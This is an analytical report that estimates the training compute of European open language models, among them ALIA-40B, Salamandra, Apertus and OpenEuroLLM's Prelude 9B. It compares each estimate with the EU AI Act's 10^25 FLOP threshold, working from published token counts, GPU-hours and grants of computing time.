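The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes three models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters. The center released the largest as ALIA-40B. The report and the *ALIA-40b Model Card* both give its parameter count as 40,433,885,184, but the report lists 40 layers and the model card lists 48. The correct number must be 48, because the published dimensions then give exactly that parameter count, while 40 layers would give only 34.4 billion.

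The newest release is an instruction-following version from the centre's language technology unit, BSC-LT's *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*; the number presumably stands for June 2026. Its base model went through three stages of training on text:

| Stage | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.37 trillion | 2.27 × 10^24 |
| Continued pretraining on high-quality data | 424 billion | 0.10 × 10^24 |
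| Extension to longer inputs | 39 billion | 0.01 × 10^24 |
| Total | 9.83 trillion | 2.38 × 10^24 |

Almost all of the pretraining tokens come from repeated passes over the data. The team went through a mixture of 2.4 trillion tokens 1.6 times, replaced part of it, and then went through the new mixture of 2.68 trillion tokens twice. Using the size of the second mixture as the number of training tokens would underestimate the compute by almost three quarters.

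The simple formula underestimates the compute used in the last stage. Most of that stage's tokens came in inputs of up to 160,000 tokens, and at that length attention takes more compute than the rest of the model. The stage is so short that correcting for this adds only about 0.6 per cent to the total.

Post-training was also brief. BSC-LT fine-tuned the model in one pass over 714,000 conversations, using 32 chips, and then trained it on about 70,000 pairs of better and worse answers, using 48. If an average conversation has 2,000 tokens, the fine-tuning took 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.02 per cent of the total. BSC-LT generated much of this data with DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, but it has published the data sets, so the compute used to generate them probably doesn't count either.

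The smaller Salamandra models each used 12.9 trillion training tokens, more than the larger model in the family. For the 7B model, which has 7.77 billion parameters, the estimated training compute is 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than for EuroLLM-22B, which is almost three times its size. The estimate for the 2B model is 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A final phase of 315 billion tokens would add about 2 per cent to each estimate if the 12.9 trillion tokens don't already include it.

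The centre has also published training times, which are consistent with these estimates for the two smaller models. Training took 49 days on 512 H100 chips for the 7B model and 36 days on 256 chips for the 2B model. To reach the estimated compute in that time, the chips must have run at about 28 per cent of peak speed for the 7B model and 22 per cent for the 2B model, at the lower end of the normal range. The true figure for the 7B model was somewhat higher because the team sometimes had only 256 chips.

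For ALIA-40B the hardware method gives a much less reassuring picture. The *Salamandra Technical Report* contains an estimate of 215 days, made while the run was still under way, and the number of chips varied between 512 and 2,048 because other users needed the machine. At the 7B model's utilisation of 28 per cent, the two extremes are

512 × (1.858 × 10^7 seconds) × 10^15 × 0.28 ≈ 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

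2,048 × (1.858 × 10^7 seconds) × 10^15 × 0.28 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second figure is above the threshold, so a regulator who knew only the chips used and the number of days they ran could not rule out that ALIA-40B crossed it.

The token count is much better evidence here. To use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a model of this size would have to process about 44 trillion tokens, more than four times the published number. The hardware figures are consistent with the published count if the team had close to 512 chips for most of the run, with utilisation of about 23 per cent, or if it had more chips and used them poorly. Utilisation would have been 11 per cent with 1,024 chips throughout and 6 per cent with 2,048.

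Some loss of efficiency would be unsurprising. MareNostrum 5 has four GPUs per node instead of the more usual eight, and each GPU has 64 gigabytes of memory, not 80. The team therefore had to split the 40B model across more nodes, which had to exchange data. It also recalculated intermediate results, and this work does not count towards the total.

Calendar time would be an even worse basis for an estimate. When Barcelona Supercomputing Center published *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure*, the model had trained for more than eight months and seen 6.9 trillion tokens. At the pace implied by the 215-day estimate, that many tokens would take about 165 days. The remaining third of the time probably went on queues, maintenance and hardware failures, all of which the technical report describes.

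An estimate based on the supercomputer's advertised speed would instead be about 17 times too low. The centre gives a peak of 260 petaflops for the 4,480 GPUs, or about 5.8 × 10^13 FLOP per second each. Supercomputing centres usually quote speeds for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need, but training uses 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about 17 times as fast.

### Distance from the threshold

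The last column of this table shows how many times larger each training run would have to be to reach 10^25 FLOP. The estimates cover pretraining, including continued pretraining where the developers list it separately.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of threshold | Factor to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3 40B | 40 billion | 372 billion | 8.9 × 10^22 | 0.9% | 112 |
| Salamandra-2B | 2.25 billion | 12.9 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.7% | 57 |
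| EuroLLM-9B | 9.15 billion | 4.04 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2.2% | 45 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4.1 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 5.6% | 18 |
| Salamandra-7B | 7.77 billion | 12.9 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6.0% | 17 |
| ALIA-40B | 40.4 billion | 9.83 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% | 4.2 |

No plausible error in the inputs would move any of these models across the threshold. Accounting for attention, post-training and synthetic data changes ALIA-40B's total by a few per cent, and the published number of tokens would have to be wrong by a factor of four for the model to cross the threshold. Applying the Commission's 30 per cent margin would not move any of the models across it either.

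A factor of 4.2 is not very large in a field where developers often increase compute tenfold from one generation to the next. The Barcelona team could reach the threshold by slightly more than doubling both parameters and training tokens, to 83 billion and 20 trillion. EuroLLM's developers would need a much larger increase, to something like 96 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens.

To reach the systemic-risk threshold without a larger model, the Barcelona team would need to train on about 41 trillion tokens. At the pace of the original run, that would take more than two and a half years of uninterrupted training. The team would also need far more text, or many more repetitions of the text it has. It already used Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque at twice their natural share.

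## How close is Apertus to the threshold?

Apertus 1.5 70B, the larger of the two current Swiss models, took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 79 per cent of the threshold. This total includes the training of its predecessor, Apertus 1.0 70B, because the newer model started from the older one's weights. The developers estimate that the earlier training took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. By comparison, ALIA-40B is at 24 per cent of the threshold.

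### The developers' count for Apertus 1.0

In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) calculated Apertus's training compute with a short program that adds up the operations in each part of the model, rather than with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. They published the program with the result.

The 70B model has 80 layers, and each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part consists of two matrices (tables of parameters) of 8,192 by 43,008. At two operations per parameter, the feed-forward parts need

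80 × 2 × 2 × 8,192 × 43,008 ≈ 1.13 × 10^11 operations

for each token. With the model's published dimensions, the program gives these figures for one token in the forward pass:

| Part of the model | Operations per token | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward parts | 112.7 billion | 75.2% |
| Attention, multiplication by parameters | 24.2 billion | 16.1% |
| Attention, comparison of tokens with one another | 10.8 billion | 7.2% |
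| Output layer | 2.1 billion | 1.4% |
| Normalisation | 0.01 billion | under 0.1% |
| Total | 149.9 billion | 100% |

Training takes three times as many operations as the forward pass alone, so 15 trillion tokens need

3 × (1.499 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP,

which matches the published estimate.

The simple formula gives a slightly lower result. The published dimensions imply 70.6 billion parameters, so

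6 × (7.06 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.35 × 10^24 FLOP,

or 6 per cent less. The missing attention is worth 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP over the whole run, and the superfluous input embeddings add back 1.0 × 10^23.

The developers' program probably overstates the compute used for attention. It assumes that the model compares every token with all 4,096 positions in the input, but a language model uses only the earlier ones, on average half of them. Counting only those, as the previous section did for EuroLLM, lowers the estimate to 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference is under 4 per cent, and the developers' higher figure is the more cautious one to compare with the threshold.

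The compute estimate needs no deduction for the tokens that the team excluded as prediction targets, about 2 per cent of the total, to stop the model from memorising text word for word. The model still processed those tokens as input, so they required practically the same compute as the others.

The estimate leaves out a final stage, in which the team trained the model on 225 billion tokens using longer inputs of up to 65,536 tokens. By the same method, this stage adds about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the total for the released Apertus 1.0 70B to 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning on 4.2 million examples added only 0.03 per cent to the pretraining compute, assuming 1,000 tokens per example.

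### Checking it against the GPU-hours

The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours on the Alps supercomputer. Dividing the estimated compute by that time gives the average speed of a chip:

(6.74 × 10^24) / (6 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

The chips are Nvidia GH200s, which have a nominal peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format the team used. Utilisation was therefore about 32 per cent, well within the normal range.

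*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured speed of 723 tokens per second per chip when 4,096 chips worked together. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours, 4 per cent less than the reported figure. The two figures are consistent, but this isn't independent confirmation, because most of the paper's authors work at the supercomputing centre that helped build Apertus, and several also co-wrote the model's technical report.

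GPU-hours alone would be weak evidence. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the 6 million an underestimate because it leaves out the loading of weights, early performance problems, failures and downtime. They estimate that repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. A regulator who multiplied those hours by the average speed above would get 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. But the chips did no useful training during most of the extra 3 million or so hours.

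Some of that time was spent on work that the team had to repeat. The software saved a copy of the model every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed, and resumed from the last copy after a failure. The lost steps didn't contribute to the final weights, so under the European Commission's general rule they probably don't count toward the threshold.

Like ALIA-40B, Apertus 1.0 70B was trained on too few tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. It would have needed about 22 trillion instead of 15 trillion. The team has published the training log, the training code and intermediate versions of the model, so an error that large in the reported token count would be hard to hide.

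### Adding Apertus 1.5

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team turned Apertus 1.0 into a model that also accepts images and sound. They converted both into tokens, 1,024 for an image of 512 by 512 pixels and 2,400 for a minute of audio, and continued pretraining on a mixture of text, images and audio. The three main stages used inputs of 8,192 tokens, and four shorter steps then extended this to 262,144.

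The total below is a calculation from their training log, not a figure from the developers. For each phase, the log gives the number of tokens, the tokens processed per second per chip, and the FLOP per second per chip. Dividing the third figure by the second gives the operations per token. For the first stage:

(3.25 × 10^14) / 713 ≈ 4.56 × 10^11 FLOP per token

(4.56 × 10^11) × (4.03 × 10^11 tokens) ≈ 1.84 × 10^23 FLOP.

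The same steps for every phase of the 70B model give:

| Phase | Tokens | Tokens per second per chip | FLOP per second per chip | FLOP per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, unpaired text, images and audio | 403 billion | 713 | 3.25 × 10^14 | 4.56 × 10^11 | 1.84 × 10^23 |
| Stage 2, images and audio paired with text | 1,208 billion | 562 | 2.57 × 10^14 | 4.57 × 10^11 | 5.52 × 10^23 |
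| Stage 3, higher-quality data | 403 billion | 428 | 1.95 × 10^14 | 4.56 × 10^11 | 1.84 × 10^23 |
| Inputs of 32,768 tokens | 60 billion | 422 | 2.33 × 10^14 | 5.52 × 10^11 | 0.33 × 10^23 |
| Inputs of 65,536 tokens | 60 billion | 365 | 2.49 × 10^14 | 6.82 × 10^11 | 0.41 × 10^23 |
| Inputs of 131,072 tokens | 50 billion | 219 | 2.06 × 10^14 | 9.41 × 10^11 | 0.47 × 10^23 |
| Inputs of 262,144 tokens | 50 billion | 119 | 1.66 × 10^14 | 13.9 × 10^11 | 0.70 × 10^23 |
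| Total | 2.23 trillion | | | | 11.1 × 10^23 |

The three main stages took about 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the long-input steps about 1.9 × 10^23. With the compute behind the starting weights, the cumulative total is

6.74 × 10^24 + 0.92 × 10^24 + 0.19 × 10^24 ≈ 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

All tokens count in full here. The model was trained to predict image and audio tokens only in the first stage, but in later stages it still had to process them to predict the text.

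This sum excludes the long-input stage of Apertus 1.0, because the new model seems to have branched off before it. Xu and colleagues started from the weights at the end of the main pretraining run. They also kept that run's position setting of 500,000 as their starting value, whereas the long-input stage of Apertus 1.0 had raised it to 12 million. If the new model had inherited that stage, the total would be 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

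The speed of the chips cancels out in this method, leaving the operations per token, which the training software calculates from the model's design. The published dimensions give the figure of 4.56 × 10^11 for inputs of 8,192 tokens if the software compares each token only with earlier ones. The log's figure therefore includes fewer attention operations than the count from the developers' program for Apertus 1.0. Using the lower count throughout reduces the cumulative total to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

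An estimate based on GPU-hours would be much too high. The three main stages took 1.5 million GPU-hours, which at the average speed of the Apertus 1.0 run would be 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the figure from the log. The chips ran more slowly in these stages than in that run, at 20 to 33 per cent of peak, and about a third of the time went on starting jobs, saving and loading copies of the model, and stalls before failures.

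Energy use is another possible check for a regulator, but the published figures for Apertus add no evidence beyond the GPU-hours, because the developers calculated them by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed 560 watts per chip. The figures are roughly 5 gigawatt-hours for Apertus 1.0, and 1.1 gigawatt-hours for the logged runs of both 1.5 models.

The team also made an 8B version of each model, and the same methods put both far from the threshold:

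| Model after pretraining | Cumulative FLOP | Share of threshold | Factor to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 7.7 × 10^23 | 7.7% | 13 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.0 × 10^24 | 10% | 9.7 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67% | 1.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 79% | 1.3 |

The 8B figure excludes a first attempt at stage 1, which the team abandoned because of a badly chosen learning rate and missing data. The team restarted from the weights from before that attempt, so it contributed nothing to the final model.

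### What the total leaves out

Xu and colleagues warn that their log omits evaluations, experiments, all post-training and some other phases. For the 70B model, the log seems to cover every pretraining stage, since the logged tokens match the planned amount for each. Evaluations and experiments don't count under the Commission's rules, so the only unlogged compute that would count is what the team used for post-training and for generating any of the model's data.

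The team first fine-tuned the model on about 155 billion tokens, then on another 45.3 billion with inputs of up to 262,144 tokens. Reinforcement learning followed, and finally two rounds of preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The estimates in this table are deliberately high:

| Left out of the log | Assumption | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 155 billion tokens at the cost of 32,768-token inputs | 8.6 × 10^22 |
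| Long-input fine-tuning | 45.3 billion tokens at the cost of 262,144-token inputs | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 375,000 answers of 14,336 tokens | 0.3 × 10^22 |
| Preference training | every prompt and answer at maximum length | 0.4 × 10^22 |
| Answers generated for preference training | 24 models, all as large as the largest | 2.9 × 10^22 |
| Text generated for fine-tuning | all 155 billion tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model | 2.2 × 10^22 |

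The first two rows are the most reliable because they use published token counts. Most of the examples in the long-input stage were short, so that stage probably used much less compute than the figure shown.

The row for reinforcement learning is the least certain. The 8B model was trained for 480 steps on roughly a million answers. The 70B model was trained for 180 steps, which gives about 375,000 answers if the number per step was the same. The assumed answer length of 14,336 tokens is the limit from a smaller experiment by the same team. Even if the true compute were ten times the estimate, it would add only 0.3 per cent of the threshold.

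The second round of preference training ran on 576 chips for less than 12 hours, which also puts an upper limit on its compute. At their full nominal speed, which the centre's power limit prevents them from reaching, those chips would have performed 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 12 hours.

The last two rows probably don't count, since the team has published both the fine-tuning mixture and the pool of generated answers. The final row's assumption also overstates the compute in one respect, because most of the fine-tuning tokens represent images. It leaves out rejected samples, but even if the team had generated ten tokens for each one it kept, the row would be only 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

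Post-training therefore adds at most about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the finished model's total to 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Including the compute used to generate data raises the total to 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

The project's compute allocation alone does not show that the 70B model stayed below the threshold. The whole Apertus 1.5 project received 9 million GPU-hours, and the logged runs of both models account for only 2 million. If about 1.9 million of the other 7 million hours had gone into training the 70B model at the speed of the Apertus 1.0 run, the model would have crossed the threshold. However, the published token counts are too low to include that much extra training.

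### Does the error margin reach the threshold?

At the upper edge of the Commission's 30 per cent margin, Apertus 1.0 70B would stand at 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold. For Apertus 1.5 70B the figure would be

1.3 × (7.85 × 10^24) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP,

just above it. Apertus 1.5 is the first of these public models for which a provider could report a figure below the threshold, satisfy the Commission's standard of accuracy, and in truth be over it.

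The estimate's actual uncertainty is much smaller than the uncertainty permitted. Counting fewer attention operations lowers the total by 3 per cent. Post-training raises it by about 2 per cent, and the rounded token counts of the long-input steps could shift it by a few tenths of a per cent. A realistic range is 7.6 to 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The pretrained model would have reached 10^25 FLOP only if its true compute were 27 per cent higher than the estimate, and none of the published inputs is uncertain enough to explain a gap that large.

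The original plan would have brought the 70B model closer to the threshold. Xu and colleagues trained it on half the intended number of tokens to free computing time for the next Apertus project. With the 4 trillion tokens that the 8B model received, pretraining would have taken about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimate at the planning stage would have given this figure.

### How much further training would cross it?

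From 7.85 × 10^24 FLOP, the remaining distance is 2.15 × 10^24. At the cost per token of the main stages, that corresponds to

(2.15 × 10^24) / (4.56 × 10^11) ≈ 4.7 trillion tokens,

a little more than twice what the team used for the 70B model this time. A new release would need post-training as well, which reduces the room for pretraining to about 4.4 trillion tokens. At the pace the developers consider realistic for Apertus 1.0, 90 days for 15 trillion tokens on 4,096 chips, the 4.7 trillion would take about four weeks.

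Ordinary updates could therefore take Apertus over the threshold. If the team made another version in the same way, starting from the weights before the long-input steps but training on the full 4 trillion tokens, the total would be about 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, including new long-input steps and post-training. The next round would cross the threshold even if it were much smaller.

Somebody else could also do the additional training, because the weights are available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a developer who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Apertus 1.5 70B, a third is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the cumulative total would pass 10^25 after an additional 2.15 × 10^24. Between roughly 4.7 and 5.7 trillion additional tokens, the modified model would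 therefore be above the threshold, but the developer who modified it would not yet be its provider.

### Why a new model would start from zero

A model's training compute includes the compute used to train any earlier weights it starts from, but not that of other models from the same organisation or with the same product name. If the next Apertus model starts from random values, its count begins at zero, not at the 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP of Apertus 1.5. A new 70B model of the same design could then train on about 22 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, and a model with 100 billion parameters could train on nearly 17 trillion.

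As a result, the Swiss team could train a new and better model on 15 trillion tokens and report less compute than for the model it replaced, although the team would have used far more in total. This gives a cautious provider near the threshold a reason to train from scratch, even where continuing from old weights would reach the same quality with less compute.

Whether a successor's compute count starts from zero depends on what it reuses from Apertus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues discuss future directions that include larger models, mixture-of-experts designs and distilling the 70B model into smaller ones. The compute used to train Apertus would count toward a larger or mixture-of-experts model only if the team built that model from existing Apertus weights, and it would not count toward a distilled model with fresh weights.

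Alps is large enough to train a model past the threshold from scratch. At the average speed of the Apertus 1.0 run, 4,096 chips would need to run for about 91 days without interruption to perform 10^25 FLOP. All 10,752 of the machine's chips of this type would need about five weeks, but they also serve climate researchers and many other users.

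## Could the computing time granted to OpenEuroLLM carry a model past the threshold?

OpenEuroLLM depends on grants of computing time, the largest of which covers more than 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC supercomputers. That grant could take a model past the threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if nearly all the hours were on the fastest chips and went into one training run. A model trained with a little over a quarter of that compute is more likely. The consortium's first full-size model, Prelude 9B, reached 5.5 per cent of the threshold.

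### The models released so far

OpenEuroLLM began with small models meant for research. OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) presents a set made with HPLT, a European project that collects web text for training language models. Each of the 38 models has 2.15 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens in a single language:

6 × (2.15 × 10^9) × 10^11 ≈ 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

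All 38 together took about 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP, a little over half the compute of the largest GPT-SW3 model. A series made with the research group Open-sci followed a month later. OpenEuroLLM (2025) describes it as a baseline for comparing data sets. The largest model in the series has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, which works out to 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP.

Prelude 9B followed in the first days of December 2026. The release announcement, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, calls it the consortium's first official model. For the calculation, the notes that accompany the training checkpoints are more useful, because there OpenEuroLLM gives 9,094,607,872 parameters and 1,192,093 training steps of 8,388,608 tokens each. That is 10.0 trillion tokens:

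6 × (9.095 × 10^9) × (1.0 × 10^13) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

EuroLLM-22B took almost exactly the same amount, with more than twice the parameters and less than half the tokens.

The team wrote those notes during the run, so the number of steps they give is the planned one, but the announcement confirms a total of about 10 trillion tokens. That total includes the last phase of about 2 trillion tokens, which GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) describes separately.

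The simple formula slightly overestimates Prelude's training compute. It counts the table of input embeddings, which holds 12 per cent of all parameters because the model has an unusually large vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. Leaving the table out and adding the compute used for attention gives 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, 5 per cent less.

Two later stages raise the total. After training on inputs of 4,096 tokens, the team extended the model to inputs of about 256,000 tokens. If that used 100 billion tokens, all at full length, it added 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The second stage is post-training for an instruction-following version, due within weeks. If it takes 20 per cent of the total compute, the share that Erben and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, the total would be about 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

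| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT reference models, each | 2.15 billion | 100 billion | 1.3 × 10^21 | 0.01% |
| Largest Open-sci reference model | 1.7 billion | 1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^22 | 0.1% |
| Prelude 9B | 9.09 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5.5% |

Only Prelude is above the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. The consortium seems to expect the lower tier's duties to apply. *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model card comes with the summary of training data that the AI Act requires.

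### The 32-billion-parameter model

The next model is already in training. The project's web page for the first one, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, announces that a dense model with 32 billion parameters is "in its opening bars". It gives no number of tokens, so any estimate of the compute rests on an assumption about them. With Prelude's 10 trillion tokens the result is

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.0 × 10^13) ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP,

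or 19 per cent of the threshold. With the 15 trillion tokens that Apertus 1.0 received, it is 2.9 × 10^24. A model of this size would need 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than five times as many as Prelude.

The 32-billion-parameter model may not be the last or the largest. In March 2026, OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) announced an 8-billion-parameter model for the summer and then "a larger model" trained with the big EuroHPC grant. Prelude and the 32-billion-parameter model roughly fit that description. But OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* sets July 2027 as the date for the final data set and 31 January 2028 for the final models, which leaves time for another model. The same schedule set July 2026 as the date for the first models, and Prelude came four months later.

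### What a GPU-hour is worth

OpenEuroLLM has announced two grants of computing time for its own work. In May 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) reported 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI, in Finland, to be used within a year. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) reported a second grant of over 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. The December announcement doesn't break down the hours by machine, which matters because an hour on the fastest chips provides more than two and a half times as much computation as an hour on the slowest.

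The project's budget does not help fill the gap. Sedlák, in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*, puts the budget at about 860 million Czech crowns, mostly from subsidies, but the project's coordinator, Hajič (2025), in *OpenEuroLLM*, lists computing time as an addition to the money.

A GPU-hour could also mean different things at different centres. EuroHPC allocates computing time in node-hours, where a node is a group of chips that share one housing. Its public listing gives 2.2 million node-hours for the MareNostrum 5 grant to AI Sweden and the German partner, Fraunhofer IAIS. Fraunhofer's *8.8 million GPU hours for multilingual LLMs* (2024) gives four times that number, and MareNostrum 5 has four GPUs per node, so one GPU-hour there is one chip for one hour. Prelude ran on 1,024 GPUs across 256 Leonardo nodes, so Leonardo also has four chips per node. JUPITER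 has 5,884 nodes with four GH200 chips each, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Épül a Jupiter, Európa első exascale gépe* (2026).

LUMI is the awkward case. Its AMD MI250X chips each contain two processors, which software treats as separate GPUs, so a GPU-hour could be a whole chip or half of one. The small HPLT models help to decide this. Each took approximately 3,000 GPU-hours, which implies

(1.29 × 10^21) / (3,000 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

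The hours are almost certainly whole-chip hours. A whole MI250X has a peak of 3.83 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit format, so utilisation would be 31 per cent. If the hours were for half a chip, utilisation would be 62 per cent, which is above the usual range and hard to believe for a batch of small research models.

Earlier training runs on the same types of chip give realistic speeds for the other machines. Training Apertus 1.0 averaged 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second per GH200 chip. The Barcelona team reached about 28 per cent of peak speed when training Salamandra-7B on MareNostrum 5. Leonardo uses Nvidia A100 chips, as Sedlák notes, and the GPT-SW3 team measured 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip on A100s in Sweden.

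| Machine | Chip | Model that supplies the speed | FLOP per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | GH200 | Apertus 1.0 70B | 1.12 × 10^18 | 8.9 million |
| MareNostrum 5 | H100 | Salamandra-7B | 1.01 × 10^18 | 9.9 million |
| Leonardo | A100 | GPT-SW3 40B | 0.44 × 10^18 | 23 million |
| LUMI | MI250X | HPLT reference models | 0.43 × 10^18 | 23 million |

Teams achieved these speeds in practice, but the chips can run faster. At 40 per cent utilisation, which is ambitious but not unusual, a training run on JUPITER would need only 7 million hours to reach the threshold. AI Sweden's grant of 8.8 million hours would provide 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at that utilisation, but only 8.9 × 10^24 at the speed achieved in training Salamandra-7B.

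The first LUMI grant is easy to convert:

(1.5 × 10^6 hours) × (4.3 × 10^17) ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Even a single run that used up the whole grant would have stopped at about 6 per cent of the threshold.

For the December grant, the result depends on the split. If all 10 million hours were on JUPITER, they would be worth 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, and if they were all on LUMI, 4.3 × 10^24. An equal split gives

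(2.5 × 10^6) × (1.12 + 1.01 + 0.44 + 0.43) × 10^18 ≈ 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The entire grant therefore falls short if the four machines have equal shares of the hours, even if the consortium ran no experiments and trained one model on all four in turn. At these speeds, it also falls short if JUPITER has four fifths of the hours and LUMI and Leonardo have the rest. The grant could be somewhat larger, since it is described as "over 10 million" hours, but AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM secures strategic access to multiple supercomputers* (2025) gives the figure as 10 million.

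### The largest plausible run

Based on earlier projects, a reasonable central assumption is that OpenEuroLLM's biggest model will take a quarter of the grant. The largest GPT-SW3 run took about 36 per cent of the GPU-hours that its developers reported for all their training. EuroLLM-22B took about 23 per cent of EuroLLM's MareNostrum 5 grant, if utilisation was 40 per cent. The logged runs of the two Apertus 1.5 models together took 22 per cent of that project's allocation.

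| Estimate | Hours in the run | Machine | FLOP | Share of threshold | Tokens for a 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.5 million | Leonardo | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11% | 5.7 trillion |
| Central | 2.5 million | JUPITER | 2.8 × 10^24 | 28% | 15 trillion |
| High | 7.5 million | JUPITER | 8.4 × 10^24 | 84% | 44 trillion |

The low estimate depends mainly on the assumption that the consortium stays on Leonardo, where it trained Prelude and where its software already works. At the speed in the table, Prelude would have taken about 1.2 million GPU-hours, or 50 days on the 1,024 chips it used. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same 10 trillion tokens would need 4.4 million GPU-hours on Leonardo, so the low estimate assumes fewer tokens. It may be too low, since a team with access to faster chips has good reason to use them for its largest run.

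A smaller award can produce a model of this size. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that four start-ups shared 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the 30-billion-parameter model from one of them, the Latvian company Tilde. An equal share would have been 2 million hours, or about 8.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The central estimate assumes the same number of hours on JUPITER, with nothing else changed. That happens to be enough to train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, as many as Apertus 1.0 was trained on, so it is a fairly natural size for the run now starting.

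The high estimate assumes that three quarters of the whole grant is on JUPITER and goes into one model. It is the only one of the three estimates close enough to the threshold for the error to matter. If the team reached 40 per cent utilisation instead of Apertus's 32, the same 7.5 million hours would yield 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Training in 8-bit numbers could have a similar effect.

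The computing time alone therefore doesn't rule out crossing the threshold. A crossing is still very unlikely with the announced model, because few teams would train a 32-billion-parameter model on 44 trillion tokens, let alone 52 trillion. It would make more sense for OpenEuroLLM to use that much compute on a larger model, such as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, but it hasn't announced one.

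JUPITER itself is large enough to train a model past the threshold. At the speed per chip reached in training Apertus, its 23,536 GH200 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 16 days. This would take 8.9 million chip-hours, about 4 per cent of what the machine offers in a year.

### Why most of the hours go elsewhere

A large training run is expensive to repeat, so developers settle as many choices as they can on small models first. OpenEuroLLM's main choice is how much text to use from each language. The consortium reported in March that it had trained a series of 2-billion-parameter models on 4 trillion tokens each to find good proportions. Each model took about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 110,000 GPU-hours on LUMI. Thirteen such experiments would use nearly all of the 1.5 million GPU-hours granted, and none of them counts towards the compute of the final model.

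The Open-sci models give an idea of how useful such experiments are. OpenEuroLLM found that the larger ones, trained on one trillion tokens of carefully filtered English text, did better than EuroLLM-1.7B on a multilingual knowledge test, including in languages that EuroLLM-1.7B had been trained on. EuroLLM-1.7B had used about four times as much compute. The comparison covers small models and problem-solving questions, so it is weak evidence of how well either model writes Estonian. But it does suggest that a poor choice of data can waste more compute than the experiments use. The ranking of data sets was also consistent across model sizes. If it hadn't been, small experiments would be of little use for planning a large run.

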